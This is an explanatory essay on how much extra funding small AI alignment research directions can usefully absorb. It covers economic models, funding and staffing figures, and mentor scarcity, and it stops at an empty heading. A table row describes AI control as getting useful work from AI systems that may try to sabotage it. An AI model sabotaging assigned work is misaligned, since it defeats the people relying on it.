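# Limits on how much funding a neglected alignment direction can use

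## What does it mean for a research direction to be unable to use more money?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It is divided into directions, each with its own problems and methods. Scalable oversight, for instance, is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Another direction, singular learning theory, uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn. Some directions have many researchers and steady funding, while others have only a few people and a small budget.

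Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside the AI companies. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety, which includes alignment, in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Companies and governments also support outside researchers, sometimes together. For example, OpenAI has funded independent alignment research through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

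More money might not get a small research direction further. If the direction lacks people who can supervise newcomers, or problems stated clearly enough for a newcomer to start on, a bigger grant buys little extra research. Economists call the amount of money a recipient can put to good use its absorptive capacity.

### Where the idea comes from

Development economists were the first to need the term "absorptive capacity", because they had to say how much capital a poor country could use. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) traces the idea to the World Bank's 1949 annual report. In 1957, Millikan and Rostow proposed that donors divide aid according to each country's capacity to use it, and in 1961 Rosenstein-Rodan used the same idea to estimate the developing world's capital needs.

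*Absorptive Capacity* (Adler, 1965) defines a country's absorptive capacity as the amount investors can put in at an acceptable rate of return, given its supply of what Adler called co-operant factors, the skilled workers, managers and engineers that capital needs to be productive. Returns normally fall as investment rises, and they fall fast where these factors are scarce. An investor who will accept a lower return therefore finds more capacity in the same country. Some of these discussions suggested a fixed ceiling, but Adler thought this unlikely because it would mean that past a certain sum a country offered no investment with a positive return.

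Adler's examples show that the shortage can be confined to one sector. A highway department may have too few engineers to plan more roads while irrigation and housing can still absorb more investment. Oil investment in the uninhabited Sahara might even face no limit, if the companies could bring in everything else they needed.

The term has since picked up other meanings. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney count four: slow disbursement of money already promised, the macroeconomic trouble that large inflows can cause, the weakening of institutions, and a fall in the marginal return, meaning the good done by the next dollar. They call the last of these the more classical sense, and it is the one that carries over to research. A research direction reaches its limit when the next dollar no longer does enough good. *Aid absorption*, an evidence review that the UK government hosts, puts the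 limit at the point where aid meets diminishing returns, which is too loose because returns can diminish from the first dollar without the money being wasted.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same limit. In the 1950s a country's absorptive capacity was a criterion for raising more aid; half a century later critics cited it to warn that aid would be wasted. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who wanted much more aid, replied that countries needed it because their capacity was limited. Both sides can be right if they mean different kinds of spending. A country without nurses gains little from more money for drugs but may gain a great deal from money to train nurses.

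GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, called this question "room for more funding". Its *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009) argued that an excellent programme is not reason enough to donate, because the donation may pay for something else. Smile Train, a charity that pays doctors to repair cleft lips and palates, appeared to be short of doctors rather than money, and it spent over half of its funds on activities far removed from the surgery it advertised. The Aravind eye hospitals in India paid for their free operations with fees from paying patients, so donations went to other things, such as spectacles and food.

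GiveWell (2021) later defined room for more funding as the total amount that the opportunities it had found could use at or above a chosen threshold of cost-effectiveness, measured in multiples of the value of giving cash to poor households. This threshold plays the same role as Adler's acceptable rate of return. Suppose GiveWell finds two malaria programmes that can each use $5 million at eight times the value of cash, and a cash programme that can use $20 million. If the threshold is eight times cash, there is room for $10 million, because the cash programme falls below it.

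In management research, "absorptive capacity" means something else. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. That ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Their evidence includes an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm can't simply hire people to gain this ability, because new technical staff take a long time to fit in and much of what they need to know is specific to the firm.

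Absorptive capacity can mean a firm's ability to take in knowledge or, in aid, an amount of money. The aid sense is the useful one for a research direction. A direction's absorptive capacity is the most it can spend per year before the next dollar does less good than the funding bar, which is the lowest marginal return at which the funder will still make a grant.

The firm sense does help in thinking about funders. Cohen and Levinthal used the term "lockout" for what happens when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, fails to notice when the field becomes worth entering, and faces a rising cost of catching up. A grantmaker, the person who finds and assesses grants for a funder, could get stuck in the same way. A grantmaker who has never backed a direction cannot recognise good work in it, so they make no grants there and learn nothing about it. This is only an analogy, but it describes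 one plausible way for a direction that could use much more money to go unfunded.

### A simple model

Suppose a funder spends x million dollars a year on a direction, and the research that results has the value

V(x) = q · c · ln(1 + x/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which climbs quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Two numbers describe the direction. Its promise, q, is the good that the very first dollar does. Its capacity, c, governs how slowly returns fall: once spending reaches c million dollars a year, the next dollar does exactly half as much good as the first one did. A direction with many mentors (researchers experienced enough to choose problems and supervise others), clear problems and working tools has a large c.

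A logarithmic curve has some support, though its exact form is a convenience. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on prioritising research, argued that returns grow roughly with the logarithm of resources in any field made up of many dissimilar, one-off problems, and cited drug approvals and historical research progress as evidence. The intuition is that nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is, so each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving it. His law concerns the total resources invested in an area, not the amount invested per year. A better source for the yearly version is *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018), which describes the concept as the idea that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises.

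The marginal return is the slope of V, which works out as q/(1 + x/c). A funder with bar b should keep spending until the slope has dropped to b. Solving for x gives the absorptive capacity:

x = c(q/b − 1)

If q is no higher than b, the direction should get nothing. We now set b = 1, so that every return is a multiple of the bar, and consider three directions that each receive $1 million a year.

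| Direction | q | c | Marginal return at $1 million | Most it can absorb | Value added by a second million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-limited | 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | $1 million | 0.7 |
| Low-promise | 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 | $1 million | 0.9 |
| Misallocated | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | $8 million | 2.9 |

The capacity-limited direction has many good ideas but lacks something other than money. Its first dollar does five times as much good as the bar requires, but that advantage is gone by the millionth dollar. The low-promise direction has people and tools to spare, but even its first dollars do little good, whoever does the work. Both receive $1 million a year, which is all they can use. The misallocated direction is as promising as the capacity-limited one and has as much spare capacity as the low-promise one, but it receives only an eighth of the $8 million a year it could use because funders have overlooked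 or misjudged it. The other $7 million would add about 12 units of value a year, compared with 7 if the same money were spent at the bar.

Budgets alone can't distinguish the three directions, because each receives $1 million. Adler made the same criticism of economists who measured a country's absorptive capacity by how much its investment had grown. He noted that investment may grow because more savings or aid became available, and that some of it may have been a mistake. Conversely, a small budget may reflect how much a direction could use, or only how much it was offered. The misallocated direction differs from the other two in its marginal return, which budgets don't show, so a funder has to test for it.

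Past results can also mislead a funder. The average dollar spent on the capacity-limited direction has done 2.0 times what the bar requires. A funder who reviewed the old grants might therefore double the budget, but the second million would return only 0.7. Barder (2006), in *Are the planned increases in aid too much of a good thing?*, distinguishes inefficiencies that affect every dollar equally from those that grow faster than the aid itself. The first kind makes aid less effective on average and lowers q in the model, while the second shrinks c. Barder's example of the second kind is hiring. A World Bank project in Kenya in the early 1990s paid local advisers, mostly from other ministries, $3,000 to $6,000 a month when a senior civil service economist earned about $250. One such project is a nuisance, but a great many drawing on the same small pool of administrators could leave a government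 unable to run its own programmes.

Absorptive capacity also depends on the funder's bar, so it can change even when the direction doesn't. If the bar is halved to 0.5, the capacity-limited direction can absorb $2.25 million and the low-promise one $4 million. If it is doubled to 2, the capacity-limited direction can absorb $375,000 and the low-promise one nothing. Funders do change their bars. When GiveWell expected to raise more in 2021 than it could spend on opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers, it set aside up to $100 million for opportunities between five and eight times as cost-effective. *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Dalton, 2017) advises people to say whether they mean a whole curve of returns or a single gap to fill. "This direction can use another $2 million" describes a gap, and it means little unless the bar is specified.

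The model leaves out at least two things. Its marginal return never falls below zero, so it can't represent harm like that in the Kenyan case, where extra money damages work already under way. It also assumes that returns fall smoothly, when sometimes they rise. Adler's example was a hydroelectric dam that earns a poor return until someone builds an aluminium smelter to use the power, so the larger investment earns the better return. A research direction might likewise need a group of a certain size before anything works, and a funder who tried it with one small grant would mistake it for a low-promise direction.

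### Capacity can grow

The value of c can change over time. Adler distinguished what a country can absorb immediately, which depends on the projects that are ready to start, from what it can absorb after three or four years of assembling the missing factors, and from what it can absorb in the long run. If the capacity-limited direction found enough mentors and tools to raise its c from 0.25 to 2, it could absorb $8 million a year instead of $1 million.

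The same improvement helps a low-promise direction much less. Each $100,000 added to c lets the capacity-limited direction absorb another $400,000 a year, and the low-promise one another $50,000. Although the two look alike, the best grant for the capacity-limited direction may be one that trains supervisors or builds tools, while the low-promise direction is best left as it is. GiveWell (2015) drew a similar line between money for "execution", which pays for more of what a charity already does, and "capacity-relevant" money, which builds up the organisation.

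Barder's main evidence that capacity responds to effort comes from HIV/AIDS programmes in developing countries. Donors spent around $50 million on them in 1987, when few doctors or nurses there could diagnose or treat the disease. Spending reached $300 million by 1996 and about $8.9 billion by 2006, as governments trained staff and learned to supervise complicated drug regimens. Barder concludes that the supply of skilled people depends on the aid itself, at least in the medium term. By Adler's standard, the spending figures alone don't prove that the last billion did as much good as it should have, but the new clinics and trained staff are good evidence that capacity grew. Barder is also wary of published estimates of a "saturation point", beyond which more aid adds nothing to growth. These range from 15% to 45% of a country's GDP, and they assume that existing bottlenecks will remain.

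A 180-fold rise over 19 years means doubling about every two and a half years, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is due to grow two and a half times in one year. A single funder's budget is not a whole field's, but if money grows much faster than c, more of it falls on the flat part of the curve. In the capacity-limited direction, $10 million produces about 4.6 units of value if spent in a single year and about 20 if spread over ten years with c unchanged. Waiting also has drawbacks when AI is moving quickly, which the model leaves out.

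Some of the growth in c comes from doing the research. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, a firm's research and development produces both new knowledge and a better ability to use knowledge from elsewhere. Similarly, a direction that pays people to work on its problems is presumably also training some of its future mentors. Some of the growth can also come from the funder's side. GiveWell's room for more funding grew from about $200 million in 2020 to an expected $450 million in 2021. GiveWell said the biggest reason for its rapid growth in recent years was that its own research team had expanded, from seventeen people in 2019 to twenty-two. It thought the biggest obstacle to finding more room had been a shortage of researchers to look for good opportunities, rather than a shortage of opportunities.

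Capacity can also shrink. Adler suspected that it had shrunk in parts of formerly French Africa as administration there declined. He also recognized that help meant to relieve a shortage has its own limits, because training takes years and a country can absorb only so much help at a time.

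## How much money and how many researchers does alignment have?

Nobody tracks total spending on alignment research. Most existing totals cover AI safety, which also includes policy work, information security and protection against misuse, so they overstate what philanthropists give to alignment. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which outsiders can only guess at.

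### Money spent, promised and hoped for

The *AI safety funder bulletin* listed eleven philanthropic funders as of August 2026. Their grants add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because a few funders give through others, and several entries are guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 90% of the 2026 figure.

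Coefficient Giving's share is the most certain of the three. In May 2026 a team leader there wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the expected $1 billion would come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and that dozens of other funders the organisation advises would add more. Much of this money pays for things other than alignment. The technical AI safety team, the part of the organisation closest to alignment, granted $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, about a third of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety that year.

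Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The bulletin's figure of $350 million for 2026 is double what Longview appeared to direct in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. By August 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants, and it planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The bulletin's guess is that $250 million of the $1 billion will go to AI safety, through a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

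Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If each owns about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes estimated before the listing, the pledges were worth about $150 billion at that valuation. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders don't have to give any of the money to AI safety.

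Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, or about $75 billion at the same price. Outside alignment researchers will probably get little of it. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic says much of its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The fund might, for example, support responses to AI's effects on jobs. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's spring valuation of $850 billion.

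Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan also finds it awkward that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

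| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven philanthropic funders, 2025 | About $550 million | Spent |
| OpenAI Foundation grants by August 2026 | $130 million | Announced |
| Coefficient Giving, AI grants in 2026 | About $1 billion | Planned |
| Longview, 2026 | $350 million | Extrapolated from half a year |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety in 2026 | $250 million | An outsider's guess |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Pledged, mostly for other purposes |
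| Anthropic founders' equity | About $150 billion | Pledged, for any cause |
| New American giving from AI wealth | $40 billion a year | Projected, for all causes |

If the founders gave even 1% of their pledged equity to alignment over ten years, that would be $150 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025.

### People

The usual unit for counting researchers is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time. A widely used count from September 2025 found about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The comparable figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical figures grows by 21% a year. The compiler listed every relevant organisation that web searches and an AI research tool could find, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website.

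This method counts the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do relevant work under another name and includes some employees who work on other things. The compiler put Google DeepMind at 30 technical FTEs, Anthropic at 40, OpenAI at 15 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 10, though a researcher at the Center thought its true number was about 18. The count left out most Chinese groups.

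In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one reader extended the trend to about 1,400 technical and non-technical FTEs in May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the earlier count had missed company staff and academics, but had no better number.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed breakdown by direction, covering about 70 directions and the year to November 2025. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, kept about 800, and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew. They warn that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. Their staff figures are therefore rough, and a range such as "1–10" allows a tenfold error.

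| Direction | What its researchers try to do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve models' behaviour by training on their outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | Study how structure forms in a network during training | 10–50 |
| AI control | Get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
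| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method would work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain networks formally enough to predict rare failures | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how different minds come to share concepts | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Build AI that models the world without pursuing goals | 1–10 |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | Find how brains produce social instincts, and adapt some for AI | 1–5 |
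| Human inductive biases | Learn how people acquire traits such as honesty, so that AI might too | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for two agents to be aligned | 3 |

The low ends of all the ranges in the review add up to more than 1,600 FTEs, well over twice the 600 in the September count. Some of the difference is double counting, since one person can appear under several directions. Much of the rest must come from iterative alignment, where the reviewers count the teams at AI companies that tune models before release. The total changes by hundreds depending on whether the definition of an alignment researcher includes those people.

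There is less disagreement about the small directions. Eighteen of them have ten or fewer FTEs each, and by the highest estimates they employ fewer than 160 people in total, less than a third of the number in iterative alignment. Many belong to alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual side of the field. The eight theory directions with an estimate have between 14 and 73 people in total. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, but the September count includes only eight people at the three active organisations it lists under that direction.

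### Talent or money?

People in the field have argued for about a decade over whether it is short of talent or money, and the prevailing answer has changed several times. In the late 2010s, the prevailing answer was talent. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argued that donors can raise money quickly while researchers take years to train, and that people who can lead or mentor are even scarcer. Others replied that a shortage of talent can come from a shortage of money, because money pays for training. One estimate put AI safety funding in 2017 at about $9 million, which is very small by today's standards.

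Money became plentiful in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February and gave AI safety about $32 million by August. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $73 million over the year. Some people left their jobs to start projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many grantees who received money after 11 August had to return it.

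Funding fell back towards its old level, but more people were now competing for it, so funders could be choosier. This raised the bar in the model above. A project that seemed to need only staff in June could therefore be short of money by December, even though the research direction itself had not changed.

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that good opportunities in AI safety lacked funding. Over half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, and many organisations depended on it for about 80% of their budgets. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning American think tanks, many think tanks outside the US, research on digital sentience, and groups close to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. Open Philanthropy's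 own staff estimated that the opportunities they recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This estimate is good evidence of misallocation in 2025, although it comes from advisers with an interest in attracting more donors.

The view in 2026 is that funding has grown faster than the field's capacity to allocate it. Grants are expected to more than triple in a year, while Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. Grantmakers are now scarce as well as researchers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants. Junior researchers look plentiful by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. However,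 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations did not have enough senior people to supervise junior researchers.

Not everyone accepts this account. One commenter, who has sometimes assessed grants for another funder, named five well-known organisations that could each use an extra $10 million. If money were plentiful, the commenter asked, why weren't they fully funded? The Coefficient Giving team leader gave four possible reasons:

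- The organisation wants money from other funders, and that is harder to find.
- It could do some good with the money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and nobody has looked again.
- It is waiting in a queue for someone to assess it.

Only the second reason means that the next dollar would do too little good. The other three leave useful grants unmade, so an organisation can be underfunded even when its main funder has plenty of money and thinks well of the organisation.

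### Who still lacks money

Advocacy groups have the clearest reason to complain about funding. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law bars it from funding political campaigns and tightly limits its support for lobbying. The new wealth may not provide this money either, since Olson reports that Anthropic's fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

Small organisations and independent researchers have a different problem. Going by the figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and it usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than applications. The average grant on Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers make quick decisions, was about $26,000.

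The budgets of the established funders of small projects have hardly grown. Manifund expects to give $6 million in 2026, the same as in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly spends the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is down to about $3 million a year and warns applicants of delays. Some new money has arrived, including a $20 million fund called Lightcone Commons, but it is much less than the extra $1.1 billion or so expected from the three largest funders.

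### Why a verdict on the field says little about one direction

A judgment about the whole field mostly describes the directions that already have most of the money and people. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, a direction with ten researchers costs $3 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Such a direction could lose all its funding, or receive three times what it can use, without noticeably changing the field's totals.

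Funders also set different bars for different directions. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a public call for applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety, marked some areas as favourites and warned that others would face a high bar. One proposal could therefore have been funded and an equally good one rejected because they were in different areas. Researchers might reasonably conclude that alignment has plenty of money or very little, depending on whether their own area was favoured.

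Staff numbers also don't show whether a direction is short of people or money. Arb Research's review lists three full-time-equivalent staff for the learning-theoretic agenda and names four funders: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British government research agency. Brainlike-AGI safety is about as small and has one named funder, the Astera Institute. The review doesn't give the size of the grants, so the learning-theoretic agenda's four funders might be offering more than three people can spend, or each might be paying for part of one salary.

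## Why can a funded direction not simply hire or train more researchers?

If a funder offered the learning-theoretic agenda enough money for ten more researchers, its three current researchers would have to find them, teach them and give them something to work on. Almost nobody outside such a small group already knows the work. Money pays for newcomers' time, but how much research they produce depends a good deal on whether they have a mentor.

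### What a mentor provides

Mentors help new researchers choose a problem. A question that looks promising to a newcomer may be a dead end for reasons that take years of work in the area to recognize. In Anthropic's four-month fellowship, for example, researchers at the company pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with them.

Mentors also catch mistakes early. A student of alignment theory could spend six months on a theorem before learning that no real neural network satisfies its assumptions, which an experienced researcher might have pointed out in the first week. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training organisation MATS Research, says that researchers take a long time to train, many drop out, and the training often requires an apprenticeship with a mentor, of whom there are few.

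An employer who can't judge a candidate's work directly can ask someone who has supervised it. The hiring managers whom MATS Research interviewed trusted a supervisor's reference more than credentials, interviews or even publications, as long as they knew the referee's standards. They found ordinary academic references of little use, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. In a small direction, perhaps two or three people can write a reference that an employer would trust.

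### How scarce are mentors?

The 23 MATS interviews are the most direct evidence. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote up the results. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

The interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore hire very selectively. They want people who can set their own research agenda and contribute straight away, because they can't spare the time to train anyone and can't risk a bad hire. The interviewees considered research taste the most important skill and the hardest to develop in others. They also complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well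 only under close supervision.

Some of the larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, so more mentors wouldn't help them.

Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions, so a funder can't use it to work out how many juniors are too many, or how many posts stay empty for lack of a supervisor. MATS also raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in the answer. Employers most wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but a small, neglected direction depends more on people who can start a new one, and few of the interviewees were hiring for that.

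*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* comes to the same conclusion about mentors, but it adds little independent evidence because it relies heavily on the MATS interviews. Its author, who had worked in AI safety for four months, read everything available in late April 2026 about hiring in the field. She warns that a few people, particularly Kidd and others at MATS, wrote most of that material.

On the supply of junior researchers, the review reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants. Pivotal, which runs one such fellowship, gives its own rate as about 3%. Small directions attract applicants too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme on cooperation between AI systems that accepted ten fellows, about 1% of applicants. The programme's mentors came from Google DeepMind, the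 University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere, so a small direction can sometimes borrow mentors for a while.

Acceptance rates exaggerate the number of people waiting, though. If 3% were typical, the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish a fellowship in 2026 would have come from 67,000 to 83,000 applications. There are presumably far fewer applicants, because people apply to several programmes and those who get in nowhere apply again. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that, of 647 participants across nine fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

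Oddly, many of these fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Perhaps too few applicants are good enough, but selectors may also be missing good people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some programmes receive thousands of applications and can spend very little time on each, and that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. If a programme already has its mentors, its empty places are a failure of selection or recruitment, and more mentors wouldn't fill them.

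Some people doubt that mentors' time is scarce. In an online debate about how to acquire research taste, one side argued that most learners need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week, and that few researchers can spare it. A critic replied that a great many researchers would gladly give half an hour a week, and that MATS finds more good mentors every six months. Both amounts come to 26 hours a year per learner, so three juniors would take 78 hours, or about two working weeks. Meetings alone therefore can't explain why mentors can take on so few juniors. Much of the other time that mentoring takes must go to reading drafts and thinking about someone else's problem.

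MATS's own figures partly support the critic. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications to be a MATS mentor grow 1.5-fold each year. In the comments he adds that MATS accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Many people are therefore willing to mentor, but MATS either doubts that most of them would be good at it or has no room for them. Mentoring for half an hour a week over a few months is also a much smaller commitment than supervising a PhD, and research taste may take years to develop.

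The total number of mentors in the field matters little to a small theoretical direction, because a mentor who runs experiments on chatbots can't do much for a student of singular learning theory. Kidd says that MATS has been moving from theoretical mentors towards experimental ones. One commenter on his essay complains that MATS has dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on what the commenter considers the real problems of technical alignment.

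### How quickly can a direction train its own mentors?

Suppose a direction has S mentors, each of whom supervises k juniors. Training takes T years, a share p of the juniors who finish become mentors in the same direction, and a fraction d of the mentors leave each year. There are kS juniors at any time, about kS/T of them finish each year, and kpS/T become mentors. Meanwhile dS mentors leave. The number of mentors therefore grows at the rate

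g = kp/T − d

and doubles in ln 2/g years, or roughly 0.69/g.

Suppose a direction has five mentors (S = 5), who each train three juniors (k = 3) for three years (T = 3). Five of the fifteen juniors finish in the first year. If 30% of those who finish become mentors (p = 0.3) and 10% of existing mentors leave each year (d = 0.1), the direction gains 1.5 mentors on average and loses 0.5. The number of mentors therefore grows by 20% a year and doubles in about 3.5 years. If each person costs $300,000 a year, the direction can use about $6 million a year at first and $12 million after the doubling. A funder who offered $20 million in the first year would have to find another use for $14 million.

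Now suppose the leading AI companies hire more of these mentors and d rises to 0.25. Growth falls to 5% a year, and doubling takes about 14 years. The direction trains people just as well as before, but most of its new mentors only replace the ones who left. If d rose above 0.3, the direction would shrink.

| Change to the example | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% a year | 3.5 years |
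| Companies hire more mentors (d = 0.25) | 5% a year | 14 years |
| Fewer juniors become mentors (p = 0.1) | 0% | Never |
| Training takes two years (T = 2) | 35% a year | 2 years |
| Each mentor takes six juniors (k = 6) | 50% a year | 1.4 years |
| Six juniors each, but half as many become mentors (k = 6, p = 0.15) | 20% a year | 3.5 years |

These inputs are illustrative, although growth of 20% a year is close to the 21% at which technical AI safety staff have been growing. The least certain input is p, the share of trainees who become mentors in the direction they trained in. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations, but neither figure measures p. If p were as low as 10%, the direction in the example wouldn't grow at all.

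Clay also arrived at about 80% for the nine fellowships together. He used AI tools and quick personal judgments about who counted as working in AI safety, and he says the figure is only a rough guide. Both percentages include people who stay in the field but change direction. For example, someone who leaves singular learning theory for a safety team at Anthropic still counts as working in AI safety, even though singular learning theory has lost a researcher.

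The formula also underestimates how long growth takes, because it counts a third of the juniors as finishing every year, even if all of them have just started. If every junior needs exactly three years, long-run growth is about 14% a year and doubling takes nearly five years. With d at 0.25, doubling takes about twenty years.

In other ways the model is too pessimistic. It leaves out people hired from elsewhere and the 3.5 juniors a year who finish without becoming mentors. If those juniors all stayed on as researchers who need little supervision, the direction could use about $1 million more each year.

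It also assumes that mentors are interchangeable and never run out of problems to hand out. The direction could spend $6 million on staff, but its absorptive capacity is lower if the last few juniors do too little good to meet the funding bar.

### Higher pay

Paying juniors more would do little, since so many people already apply, but paying mentors more might lower d. In a January 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said he believed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered more than $300,000 for most roles. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, another nonprofit, earned $100,000 to $170,000, and guessed that mid-level and senior people on the safety teams of the leading AI companies earned over $1 million.

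Few nonprofits can match that, and matching it might not be enough. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that AI companies find it almost as hard to keep elite researchers as to hire them, even after offering enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources.

A raise for mentors would still cost little compared with what it could save. Raising the cost of five mentors from $300,000 to $600,000 each adds $1.5 million to a $6 million budget. If that brought d down from 0.25 to 0.1, the direction would double in 3.5 years instead of 14. Nobody knows whether money has so large an effect on people who chose an obscure research subject, but a funder could ask the five mentors what would make them stay.

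Paying mentors more helps only if it keeps them in the direction or brings back some who left. When two groups in the same direction bid for the same five mentors, salaries rise but the direction gains no mentors.

### Scientists from other fields

A direction can also recruit people who already know how to do research, which looks most promising for mathematical directions. Many mathematicians who have never worked on AI already know the algebraic geometry behind singular learning theory, and senior ones have supervised students. Cohen and Levinthal describe students who learned a second programming language faster because they already knew one, and a geometer should have a similar head start.

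There is some evidence that research experience carries over to alignment. Kidd says MATS fellows with prior research experience do much better on average than those with less. Anthropic says its programme has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics, and the programme doesn't require experience in machine learning. But these fellows are mostly early in their careers. The median MATS fellow is 27, and only about 15% already have a PhD. This evidence therefore doesn't show how established professors do when they switch to alignment.

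A few such people would make a large difference to a small direction. If one outsider a year became a mentor in the example above, the number of mentors would grow from five to ten in about two years instead of 3.5. With d at 0.25, that growth would take about 3.6 years instead of 14, so one recruit a year would almost make up for the companies' extra hiring.

Experienced researchers may be hard to recruit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that safety research has moved out of universities and into AI companies and nonprofits, which have more resources and can move faster. A professor who wants to work on alignment may therefore have to give up a secure post or work without colleagues who share that interest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds few routes into the field for experienced people, and says that organisations often have to choose between experience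 and commitment to the cause. At the time of Kidd's interview, MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers.

The newcomer's taste may also be a poor fit. A good mathematician knows which theorems are interesting, but not necessarily which ones would help anyone build a safer AI system. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that it's very hard to get people to work on the right problem, because they drift to an easier one that turns out to be useless. Existing mentors would also have to spend time with the established scientist, though presumably for months rather than years. I expect recruiting established scientists to be the best remedy for a theoretical direction, but I base that more on arithmetic than on experience.

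### Research managers

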